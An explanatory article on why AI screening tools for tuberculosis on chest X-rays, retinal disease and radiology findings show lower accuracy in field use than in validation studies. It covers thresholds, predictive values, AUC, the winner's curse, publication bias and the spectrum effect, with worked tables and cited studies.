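# Why AI screening tools lose accuracy between validation studies and field use

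## How the accuracy of a screening tool is measured

An AI screening tool is software that scores a person's image, sound or recording for signs of a disease, to help health workers decide who gets further testing. Some check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and others check photographs of the retina for eye damage from diabetes. These tools matter most where specialists are scarce, because a team with a portable X-ray machine and the right software can screen a village that has no radiologist.

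Developers and researchers test AI screening tools in validation studies, which compare a tool's results with the truth in a chosen set of people, before or apart from routine use. These studies often report high accuracy. In field use, where ordinary staff routinely use the tools on the people who come to be screened, the same tools often do worse, or appear to. Telling a real drop in accuracy from an apparent one requires a few ideas from clinical epidemiology, the study of how tests and treatments perform in patients. These ideas apply to any diagnostic test, whether or not it uses AI.

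Much of the evidence comes from tuberculosis (TB), a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs. TB is curable, but health services missed an estimated 2.6 million of the 10.8 million people who fell ill with it in 2023, according to *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) from the World Health Organization (WHO). About half of the people found to have TB in community surveys report no symptoms, so a clinic that waits for patients to come in will not see them. Software that reads chest X-rays for TB is called computer-aided detection (CAD). WHO has recommended it since 2021 and approved six products for people aged 15 and over in June 2025, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of the WHO notice published by the patient organisation EATG.

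### One person's path, from X-ray to treatment

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes tents where a research team screened 52,835 people for tuberculosis (TB) between June 2022 and March 2024. Suppose a 45-year-old man walks past one near a market outside Kampala, Uganda. Staff ask him about cough, earlier TB and HIV, then X-ray his chest with a portable machine. A computer-aided detection (CAD) program, qXR version 3.2, analyzes the image on the spot and gives it a score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

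Staff need a threshold to act on that number, the score at or above which a person is flagged. In the study's first month the threshold was 0.5, the manufacturer's recommendation, and the man would have gone home. The team then lowered it to 0.2, and four months later to 0.1. From the second month on, staff would have asked him for sputum and sent the sample to a local health facility for Xpert, a rapid molecular test for TB. A positive Xpert result leads to treatment, but the X-ray score alone does not, because WHO defines a screening test as one that separates people likely to have TB from people very unlikely to have it, and leaves the diagnosis to further tests.

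The score is easy to misread as a probability, which Sung and colleagues warn against. In their data, only 23.7% of people who scored 0.9 or higher had a positive Xpert result.

### The two-by-two table

To judge whether the software was right about a patient, a study needs a reference standard, the test or procedure it treats as the truth about who is ill. For TB this is usually Xpert or a culture, in which a laboratory grows the bacteria from sputum. Some studies have instead used a radiologist's reading of the same X-ray. Geric, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays*, consider that a poor choice because radiologists disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. Researchers must also decide how to classify some laboratory results. Of the 382 positive Xpert results in Uganda, 81 were "trace" results, the faintest kind,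 and the team counted them as TB.

Once every person has both a tool result and a reference result, four groups exist and no more. Take 1,000 people of whom 10 have TB. That is a prevalence of 1%, the figure WHO uses in its own worked example and slightly above the 0.7% of people who tested positive in Uganda. At a threshold of 0.5, Sung and colleagues estimated that qXR flagged 79.1% of people with TB and correctly passed over 94.8% of people without it. In whole people:

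| | Has TB | Does not have TB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.5 or more) | 8 | 51 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 939 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Two of the standard measures, sensitivity and specificity, use the table's column totals. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 8 of 10. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag, here 939 of 990. The other two measures use the row totals. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 8 of 59, or about 14%. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease, here 939 of 941, or 99.8%.

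Researchers tend to report sensitivity and specificity, but a nurse using the tool needs to know whether a flagged person is ill. In this example, the person probably doesn't have TB, even though the tool is working as expected. The flag raises the chance of TB from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 7, which is enough to justify a sputum test but far too little to justify months of drugs.

### Moving the threshold

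In any test that gives a numerical result, lowering the threshold flags more people who are ill and also more people who are not. The figures below apply the Ugandan estimates at two thresholds to the same 1,000 people.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 79.1% | 89.9% |
| Specificity | 94.8% | 83.6% |
| People with TB flagged, of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| People without TB flagged, of 990 | 51 | 162 |
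| PPV | 14% | 5% |

The lower threshold detects one more person with TB but requires 111 more people without it to produce sputum. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many Xpert cartridges the programme can afford and how much harm an undetected case does, so it cannot be decided from statistics alone. A popular shortcut is to choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index is 0.739 at the higher threshold and 0.735 at the lower, almost the same for two quite different programmes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to the index because it weighs a missed case and a false alarm equally, which is almost never right in medicine.

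For TB, WHO wants about 5% of the people a programme refers for diagnostic testing to have the disease. For a test used as the only screening step, at 1% prevalence, it translates this into minimums of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The Ugandan estimates at 0.1 nearly meet these minimums, though the sensitivity estimate depends on an assumption about people who were not tested.

### What the AUC measures

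Because sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, researchers often report a single number that covers all thresholds. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold produces a curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A tool that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every person with the disease above everyone without it has an AUC of 1. The estimated AUC for qXR in Uganda was 0.92.

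The AUC measures how well a tool's scores rank ill people above healthy people. If the scores do not separate the two groups, no threshold will make the tool useful. But a clinic uses a single threshold, and the AUC does not measure how well the tool performs there. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's outputs by 100 leaves its AUC unchanged. If qXR's outputs were divided by 100 and the threshold stayed at 0.5, the software would flag nobody, yet its AUC would still be 0.92. A tool with an AUC of 0.92 can also have a PPV of only 14%, because the AUC compares one ill person with one healthy person, while the tent has 99 healthy people for each ill one.

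Specialists disagree about how much weight the AUC deserves. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, preferred sensitivity and specificity, partly because the AUC includes thresholds that no one would use and implicitly fixes the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms. Much of their criticism was that radiologists left many images without the confidence score that the calculation needs. That problem does not apply to software, which scores every image it can read. Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC as a measure of ranking and recommend reporting it with a measure of clinical usefulness that accounts for the harms of both errors. They add that no AUC value is high enough to show that a tool is useful. Neither position supports buying a tool on its AUC alone.

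### Where the figures come from

A sensitivity of 90% can come from different kinds of study. In internal validation, developers test the software on people from the same population that supplied its training data, such as by holding back a fifth of the images. This shows whether the software learned something general or memorised its examples. Van Calster and colleagues define external validation as testing on people from another place, period or kind of setting. Researchers can do this without seeing patients, by running the software on stored X-rays with known diagnoses. When WHO assessed CAD for its 2021 recommendation, it required that developers have no access to the X-ray collections used for evaluation, according to its *Summary of the evidence and rationale*.

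A prospective study enrols people as they arrive and runs the tool on them immediately, so blurred images, power cuts and missing sputum samples affect its results. It still has research staff, a protocol and usually more money for confirmatory tests than a health service. The screening in the Ugandan tents came close to field use, since the team screened passers-by under ordinary conditions, but the team lowered the threshold to 0.1 partly to use spare testing capacity for research.

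In field use, a programme sends only flagged people for Xpert, so the bottom row of the two-by-two table is missing. The programme learns that 8 of the 59 people flagged had TB, but not that the software missed 2 people with TB and correctly cleared 939 without it. It can therefore calculate PPV, but not sensitivity or specificity. Reports that a tool performs worse in the clinic often compare a PPV from the field with an AUC or a sensitivity from a validation study, and those figures would differ even if the tool performed identically in both places.

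Passing one external validation does not permanently establish a tool's accuracy. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients and measurement methods differ between places and change over time. Software also changes, and Geric and colleagues noted that by 2023 newer versions had replaced every CAD product that WHO had assessed for its recommendation.

Studies also differ in whom they test. Triage tests people who seek care with symptoms, while screening tests people regardless of symptoms. The Ugandan tents were used for screening, and about a third of the people tested there had coughed in the past month. WHO's CAD guideline gives three reasons for judging the two uses separately. First, people who are screened tend to have earlier disease that shows less on an X-ray, so the same threshold may give different sensitivity and specificity. Second, TB is less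 common among them, typically under 5% compared with 10–20% in triage. Third, missing an illness in someone who came for help has different ethical consequences from missing it in someone a health worker stopped in the street.

WHO's 2025 target profiles drop the word "triage" and call both uses screening, on the grounds that only the population differs. But by the guideline's reasoning, accuracy figures change with the population, so the older distinction remains useful for reading studies. Under the 2025 profiles, people with TB symptoms also go straight to a diagnostic test without being screened first.

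### Four meanings of "lost accuracy"

People say that a screening tool has lost accuracy when it performs worse than expected after launch. They may mean any of four events, which have different remedies. Every cause discussed in the following sections falls under one of these events.

The tool's error rates may really have changed. In Uganda, TB was about equally common in people above and below 40, but 26.0% of the older group scored 0.1 or more, against 9.0% of the younger, probably because older people's lungs have more scars and other diseases. If the same team moved its tents to places where mostly older people gather, specificity would fall without any change to the software. In the evaluations WHO reviewed, the same program at the same threshold had substantially different sensitivity and specificity from one setting to the next.

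Alternatively, the study may have measured the error rates wrongly, so the tool never had the published accuracy. The team in Uganda did not ask people who scored under 0.1 for sputum, so it had to assume how many of them had TB. At a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity is 79.1% if the assumed share is 0.1%, and 65.6% if it is 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence. Newman and Kohn (2020), in *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, treat such faults as problems of internal validity. Internal validity is whether a study's results are true for the people in it, and is different from internal validation. They show that some design faults inflate sensitivity or specificity and others lower them, so a corrected figure can be higher or lower than the published one.

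The chance that a positive result is correct can change even when both error rates stay the same, because it also depends on the share of people tested who are ill. With the sensitivity and specificity in the table above, PPV would be about 73% in a triage clinic where 150 of every 1,000 patients had TB, compared with 14% in the tent. Staff who move from the clinic to the tent will find that far more of their positive results are false alarms, and may well conclude that the software has got worse.

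Finally, there may be no usable result, or nobody may act on it. In Uganda, 542 eligible people had no X-ray result on record. Of the 8,038 people whom staff asked for sputum, about 10% had no valid Xpert result, and the accuracy estimates cover only people able to produce a sample. A sensitivity of 79.1% therefore does not mean that the programme found 79.1% of the people with TB who came to its tents. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, says the value of a CAD programme depends on clinic workflow and the capacity for confirmatory testing as well as on accuracy. WHO's *Screening and triage of TB using computer aided detection software* (2024), a draft of its rules for manufacturers, requires companies seeking approval to show that their software detects the disease, but leaves studies of whether using it benefits patients to health ministries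 and programme managers.

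## How much accuracy is lost, and how often

Medical AI tends to be more accurate where it was developed than elsewhere. Chen, Li and Lin (2026), in *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, compared AI systems with clinicians who judged the same cases. In the country or city where they were developed, the AI systems were right 82.9% of the time and the clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI systems were right 74.1% of the time and the clinicians 76.3%, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

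These figures come from a narrow selection. Chen and colleagues started with 296,499 articles on AI listed up to January 2024 in MEDLINE, a large index of medical journals. They used text classifiers and manual checks to narrow these to 6,188 about models that inform care, and then to 510 about "mature" tools, which regulators had approved or clinics were already using. About two-thirds of the 510 lacked performance figures or basic facts about the patients, so they reported too little to show whom the tools work for. Excluding these 339 left 171 studies covering 209,772 patients.

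The averages of 82.9% and 74.1% come from different studies of different tools, for conditions ranging from sepsis to breast cancer, so the roughly nine-point difference between them does not measure any one tool's loss. Accuracy here is the share of all answers that are correct, so it also depends on how common the disease is. If 1% of people have TB, software that flags nobody is 99% accurate. The comparison with clinicians is more reliable because the AI systems and the clinicians judged the same cases. The AI systems went from 5.6 points ahead to 2.2 points behind.

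### The same software on new data

To measure what a tool loses, researchers have to put the same software through both internal and external validation. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, found 83 studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that did this, covering 86 algorithms. Performance fell on the outside data for 70 of the 86, or 81%. That count includes any fall, however small. A news report on the review, AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full spread in percentages, which correspond to these numbers of algorithms:

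| Change in AUC on outside data | Algorithms, of 86 |
|---|---|
| Rise of 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rise of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Less than 0.05 either way | 40 |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 21 |

Nearly half of the algorithms changed little in accuracy. Among those with larger changes, 42 fell and 4 rose. If new data only added noise, falls and rises would be about equally common. Another review, *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), covered papers from 2015 to 2019 and found an average fall of 6% across 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

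Evidence on newer software is limited. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) found six studies of CT and MRI scans, published between January 2022 and June 2025, that reported results both where the software was developed and elsewhere. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03, and four of the studies reported sensitivity and specificity for both settings. The table also includes the neck-fracture AUCs from *SpineMAE* (2026), a paper on a newer fracture detector.

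| Task | Sensitivity, inside → outside | Specificity, inside → outside | AUC, inside → outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest CT | 87.9% → 83.4% | 87.2% → 91.2% | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% | 0.95 → 0.91 |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 79.5% → 74.3% | 91% → 92.8% | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Neck fracture on CT | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% | 0.95 → 0.85 |

Suleman and colleagues conclude that specificity falls more than sensitivity, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the neck-fracture study. In two of the other studies, specificity rose and sensitivity fell. Both changes would happen if the software gave lower scores at the new hospital while the threshold stayed the same.

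The training data also matter. In a study of multiple sclerosis on brain MRI, software trained on both real and artificial lesions reached an AUC of 0.933 on outside data, compared with 0.836 for software trained only on real lesions.

The neck-fracture software came from a 2022 contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. Its specificity fell from 94% in the contest to 70% when Harper and colleagues tested it on 50 trauma patients with a fracture and 50 without, an older group than the contest's. That is 15 false alarms among the 50 patients without a fracture, compared with the 3 expected at 94%. With only 50 such patients the estimate is rough, but the plausible range is about 56% to 81%, well below 94%. Sensitivity did not improve in exchange, so changing the threshold could not restore the contest performance.

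A larger test of software from the same contest had different results. Hu, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Performance of Models from the 2022 RSNA Cervical Spine Fracture*, ran seven top models on 1,828 scans that an emergency department took over one year, with no exclusions. On scans without contrast dye, specificity averaged 92.9% but sensitivity only 67.0%. On scans with dye, sensitivity was higher, averaging 81.9%, but specificity averaged only 72.1% and ranged from 16.4% to 92.8% across models. So even for one task in one hospital, whether missed fractures or false alarms increase depends on the model and the type of scan. All seven models did worse than in the contest, although their average AUC was still 0.89 without dye and 0.88 with it.

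### Picking the winner

It is unsurprising that the seven models did worse. A contest ranks entries by score, so the top entries are usually both good and lucky. The luck does not carry over to new data, so their scores fall back toward their true level. This is regression to the mean. When it results from choosing the best of several candidates, statisticians call it the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a correction.

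Suppose a team trains ten models, each of which is right on 80% of images in the long run, and tests them all on the same number of images. Some will score above 80% by chance and others below. If the team publishes the best score, it will on average publish roughly the following:

| Test images | Best of 10 models | Best of 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 89% |
| 500 | 83% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 81% | 81% |

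Suppose ten models are each 80% accurate. The one that scores highest on a set of 100 test images will score about 86% on average. A hospital that then tests that model on new images will find about 80% and report a six-point loss of accuracy, even though the patients, scanners and software have not changed. These figures assume that the models make independent mistakes. Real models tend to fail on many of the same images, which makes the effect smaller.

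Test sets in medical imaging AI are often small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. The median test set for papers on classifying images held 500 images. More than 80% of all the papers claimed to beat rival methods, typically by about one percentage point, and in 86% of the classification papers the risk that the claim was false exceeded 5%. Christodoulou and colleagues say one cause is that teams test many models on the same images and report the best.

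Accuracy can drop between two test sets even within a single contest. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (2022) compared the public and hidden rankings of eight contests on the website Kaggle and found that scores often shifted between the two by more than the gap between the winner and the top 10% of entries. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* (2018) reports the most extreme case. The team that led a contest's public ranking with a perfect AUC of 1.0 finished last on the hidden images with 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Both sets of images came from the same collection, so a change of hospital cannot explain the drop.

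Selecting the best performers could plausibly produce many of the small declines that Yu and colleagues counted. It is a poor explanation for declines of 0.10 or more unless the original test sets were tiny, and a worse one for a 24-point drop in specificity.

Publication bias makes the estimate even less certain. Kocak, Bulut and colleagues (2023), in *NEgatiVE results in Radiomics research (NEVER)*, examined a random sample of 149 papers on radiomics, which predicts disease from numerical measurements of images, and found that leading radiology journals strongly favour positive results. If journals mostly publish impressive first results, later tests will look like declines. But if developers leave failed outside tests unpublished, reviews will understate the decline. It is unclear from the reviews which effect is larger, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation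 of their review.

### Tools that kept their accuracy

Some tools do stay accurate in new settings. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026) pooled studies of software that checks retinal photographs for age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 94% in the nine studies with external validation, compared with 90% and 91% in the five without it. Results from high-income and poorer countries were also similar, although only three studies came from poorer countries, and specificity there could plausibly be anywhere between 81% and 99%. The section "Unreadable images, different equipment and clinic routines" covers a more direct example, a retinal tool that stayed accurate in later use.

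A tool can meet its benchmark on one measure and do less well on another. Sarah Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues tested Transpara 1.74A, which reads mammograms, before Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York put it into use. According to AuntMinnie's *AI's performance in clinical settings may differ from literature* (2025), the vendor's benchmark was that the software would rate more than 90% of detected cancers as elevated risk, and it rated 92% that way. It marked the right place in the breast for only about 80%, which would matter to a radiologist who relies on the marks to decide where to look.

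Good results on outside data also need checking. Yu and colleagues warn that a tool may do better on outside data because information about the test images leaked into its training, or because the outside patients were unrepresentative. In one case they examined, Pearson reports in *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, a public collection of breast ultrasound images contained "very straightforward examples". *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026) lists a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 and a model based on brain-wave recordings whose accuracy rose from 99.7% to 99.9% on another hospital's data. Accuracy that close to perfect is a reason to look for leakage.

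Comparisons of commercial products with research software also give mixed results. For fractures on CT, *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) found a sensitivity of 77% for commercial products, which independent teams had tested on outside data, and 88% for non-commercial software. For bleeding in the brain, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, found almost the same sensitivity for commercial systems (89.9%) and research algorithms (89.0%). Yet they describe sensitivity in clinical use as 7–8% below benchmark results, which is hard to reconcile with their own pooled figures. Both analyses compare results from different studies, with different patients.

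### Causes, and clinics with few resources

The cause of a drop in accuracy is hard to infer from its size. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger drops and found none. Only three of the 83 studies they reviewed collected any data prospectively, and all six studies reviewed by Suleman and colleagues used existing hospital scans. Tests on existing data can detect a change in a tool's error rates but mostly miss the practical failures that a prospective study picks up.

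Wadie (2026), in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed 20 studies of AI in places such as emergency departments, mobile vans and village health posts, covering about 78,000 patients. Median sensitivity was 93.6% and specificity 90.6%. But 14 of the 20 studies were at risk of verification bias, because some patients didn't receive the reference standard or received a different one, and in six studies the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. Wadie rated the certainty of the evidence very low. In the six studies with the fewest design faults, median sensitivity was 90% and specificity 85%. Wadie considers the conclusions robust because the median AUC stayed at 0.91, but six studies of different diseases are too few to show much either way.

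Small studies also had better results than large ones. The lowest sensitivity was 85.7% in studies of fewer than 200 patients and 62.5% in studies of more than 1,000. Journals that prefer positive results would produce this pattern, since a small study with a poor result is easy to leave unpublished.

The surveys contain very little evidence on low-resource clinics. Of the patient groups whose location Chen and colleagues could identify, 4.9% came from lower-middle-income countries and none from low-income ones. In the lower-middle-income group, AI was right 76.7% of the time and clinicians 82.2%, but with so few studies the difference could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues argue that a tool no better than a clinician is still useful where clinicians are scarce. They also caution that matching overworked staff with poor equipment does not prove that a tool is good enough, because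 the accuracy of those staff may be a low standard.

Wadie reports median sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 85% in seven studies from poorer countries, against 95.2% and 94.5% in eight studies from high-income countries. The diseases and thresholds differed between the groups, so country income may not explain the gap. Among the five TB studies, specificity ranged from 28.1% to 96.9%, and Wadie attributes the lowest values to programmes that chose to catch as many cases as possible. A TB cohort from five countries better shows how scores vary between places ("Cut-off scores that do not carry over"). None of Wadie's 20 studies ran the same tool in both a rich and a poor country, which would separate the effect of the clinic from the effect of the software.

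## Differences between the patients studied and the patients screened (spectrum effect)

A tool's accuracy also depends on the patients. Sensitivity is an average over everyone in a study who has the disease, from people with a faint patch on one lung to people who can barely breathe. Specificity is an average over everyone who does not have it, whether they are in perfect health or have some other lung disease. If the mix of patients changes, both averages can change, even if the software gives each kind of patient the same scores as before. Epidemiologists described this spectrum effect long before anyone used AI to read X-rays.

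### The blood test for bowel cancer

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why doctors so often welcome a diagnostic test and later lose faith in it. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, they put much of the blame on studies that included too narrow a range of people with and without the disease. One of their two examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that some bowel tumours release. A group in Montreal had found CEA in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, but in none of the healthy people or patients with diseases of other organs whom they tested.

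LeBel, Deodhar and Brown (1972), in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*, tried the test at the Cleveland Clinic with materials from Montreal. It detected 65% of bowel cancers. After they improved the procedure, it detected 46 of 56 (82%), but it was also positive in 28 of 38 patients who had an inflamed bowel but no cancer. Both patients with diabetes and both with chronic kidney disease also tested positive.

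The choice of patients explains the false alarms better than poor laboratory work does. The two laboratories tested 21 samples independently, and Montreal also got a positive result for all six from patients with an inflamed bowel but no cancer. Another team had found only one positive result among 41 people with colitis, and that person turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues pointed out that most of that team's patients were outpatients, while their own were extremely ill and needed surgery.

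The test's sensitivity also depends on how far the cancer has spread. Laboratory guidance from North Bristol NHS Trust in England gives it as 3% for the earliest stage (Dukes A), 25% for stage B and 45% for stage C. *Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* reports an average of 53% across the patients in published studies. That average is not a useful estimate for a screening programme, which aims to find cancers at stage A.

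The same fault still affects research on cancer blood tests. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer* (2026), a review, attributes much of the gap between early results and real-world performance to studies that compare healthy volunteers to people already diagnosed with advanced cancer.

### How the mix of patients changes the figures

A simple model with bell curves shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a CAD program's scores average 0 for people with healthy lungs, 1 for people with mild TB and 2.5 for people with severe TB, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 in each group. If the program flags everyone who scores 1.28 or more, it flags 10% of the people with healthy lungs, so its specificity is 90%.

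The threshold lies 1.22 standard deviations below the average score of people with severe TB and 0.28 above the average score of people with mild TB. On a bell curve, 89% of severe cases and 39% of mild ones score above the threshold, so the software detects them. In a hospital where 80% of the people with TB have severe disease, overall sensitivity is 0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 39%, or 79%. In a village where 20% have severe disease, it is 0.2 × 89% + 0.8 × 39%, or 49%.

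Specificity changes in the same way. Suppose that the people without TB have scarred lungs, from an old infection or years of dust, and that their scores average 0.8. The threshold is now only 0.48 above their average, the software flags 32% of them, and specificity falls from 90% to 68%. Four combinations are possible:

| People with TB | People without TB | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
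| 80% severe | Healthy lungs | 79% | 90% | 0.92 |
| 20% severe | Healthy lungs | 49% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 80% severe | Scarred lungs | 79% | 68% | 0.82 |
| 20% severe | Scarred lungs | 49% | 68% | 0.62 |

The software and the threshold are the same in all four rows. The AUC also falls, so a new threshold cannot restore the lost accuracy. To restore 79% sensitivity in the village, the programme would need to lower the threshold to about 0.35. Specificity would then be 64% if the villagers without TB had healthy lungs and 33% if they had scarred lungs.

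*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) simulates a disease that shades gradually into health, as diabetes and high blood pressure do. Doctors diagnose such diseases by setting a cutoff, and a test with some measurement error mostly misclassifies people close to it. The paper compares two simulated populations, in both of which 20% of people had the disease. When the whole population formed one bell curve, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the ill and the well formed two separate peaks, with few people near the cutoff, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

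Triage patients have more advanced disease than people who are screened, and those without the disease are more likely to be ill with something else. So a test that moves from a hospital to the general population typically loses sensitivity and gains specificity, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues, and one that moves the other way does the reverse. Such moves usually change prevalence too, which is one reason sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence. The spectrum effect might also explain why two scan-reading tools in Suleman and colleagues' review lost sensitivity and gained specificity at a new hospital, since milder cases and healthier patients without the disease would be enough to cause both changes.

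### Studies that recruit the ill and the well separately

Researchers get the two-hump pattern when they compare hospital patients who have a confirmed disease with healthy people recruited elsewhere. Epidemiologists call this a case-control design. It is cheap because nobody has to test thousands of people to find a few dozen who are ill, but it leaves out most of the hard cases.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured this effect across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Case-control studies produced ratios about 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 4.5. For example, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic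 odds ratio of 9 ÷ (1/9), or 81. Dividing that by three gives 27, and a test with that ratio might have a sensitivity and specificity of 84% each, or a sensitivity of 75% if specificity stayed at 90%.

*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar analysis of a later set of studies. Where researchers had compared severe cases with healthy people, the diagnostic odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, but the plausible range ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so that result alone does not show that the design inflates accuracy. Lijmer and colleagues' estimate is firmer. It is also close to the 3.9-fold increase in the diagnostic odds ratio calculated from the bell curves when the share of severe cases rises from 20% to 80%.

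The choice of patients affects the accuracy of some tests much more. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a methods review, cites a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms as in studies of women without symptoms.

In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a new test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, 10% of whom have one. A case-control study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and found 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. From those figures, the doctor would calculate that 78% of patients with a positive result need treatment. A study of the general population found 72% sensitivity and 92% specificity, which lowers the proportion to 50%.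 Both calculations use the correct local prevalence, so adjusting for prevalence is not enough if the sensitivity and specificity come from patients unlike the doctor's own.

Lijmer and colleagues studied tests from the 1990s and earlier, but the mix of cases matters for AI as well. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested software that suggests skin diagnoses on 2,500 new cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. One of its top three suggestions matched the diagnosis of a panel of dermatologists for 74% of photographs taken by clinicians and 71% of those taken by patients. When the researchers resampled the cases so that each skin condition was as common as in the data used to develop the software, the figures rose to 84% and 79%, with no change to the software or the photographs. Age,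 sex and other demographic factors were not associated with the software's errors, but certain categories of skin condition were.

### Milder tuberculosis outside the clinic

Between May 2018 and May 2019, mobile health camps in rural KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, offered free check-ups to residents aged 15 and over. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* (Fehr, Konigorski et al., 2021) reports that the camps X-rayed 9,914 people and found TB bacteria in the sputum of 99. Of those 99, 79 had no cough, fever, night sweats or weight loss. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience, who did not know the test results, read 19 of the 99 X-rays as normal.

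The team used CAD4TB version 5, which scores X-rays from 0 to 100, and started with a threshold of 60 because studies in clinics had found it more than 80% sensitive. In a pilot with 1,090 people, the software flagged only 54 of the 198 X-rays that the radiologist considered abnormal, so the team lowered the threshold to 25. At the original threshold, the software would have flagged about two-thirds of the 99 people found to have TB. Its true sensitivity at that threshold is probably lower, because the team took no sputum from 3,772 people who had no symptoms and scored below 25.

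The AUC for detecting these 99 people was 0.78. CAD4TB version 6, which the team later ran on the same images, reached 0.79. Both versions had an AUC of 0.96 for another 172 people, whose X-rays looked like TB to the radiologist although the laboratory found no bacteria. Those people had conspicuous abnormalities by definition, since the X-ray was the only evidence that they had TB. A study that took its cases from such a group would report excellent accuracy.

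Better software may not solve this problem, because the radiologist did no better. He flagged 80.8% of the people with TB, with a specificity of 66.9% among people who gave sputum. Version 6 at a threshold of 47 flagged 82.8%, with a specificity of 62.6%. Some early TB may not show on an X-ray. Fehr and colleagues, however, note that the public image collections available for training CAD consist of TB that doctors diagnosed in clinics, and suggest that developers might train software to recognise subtler disease. The maker of CAD4TB has not published what kinds of patients supplied its training images, so it is unclear how much the software could improve.

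Even among people who seek care, software misses a larger share of the less severe cases. A rough measure of severity is whether a technician can see TB bacteria in a sputum sample under a microscope. When there are too few to see, doctors call the disease smear-negative and need a culture or a molecular test to confirm it. In *Chest X-ray Analysis With Deep Learning-Based Software as a Triage Test*, Tavaziva, Harris and colleagues (2022) collected the X-rays and records of 3,727 people with symptoms from four studies, of whom 645 had confirmed TB. They ran three products on every X-ray, using one threshold per product. The table gives the difference in sensitivity, in percentage points, adjusted for other patient characteristics.

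| Product | Smear-negative compared with smear-positive | With HIV compared with without HIV |
|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB version 6 | −12.3 | −13.4 |
| Lunit INSIGHT version 3.1 | −17.2 | +2.2 |
| qXR version 2 | −16.6 | −13.4 |

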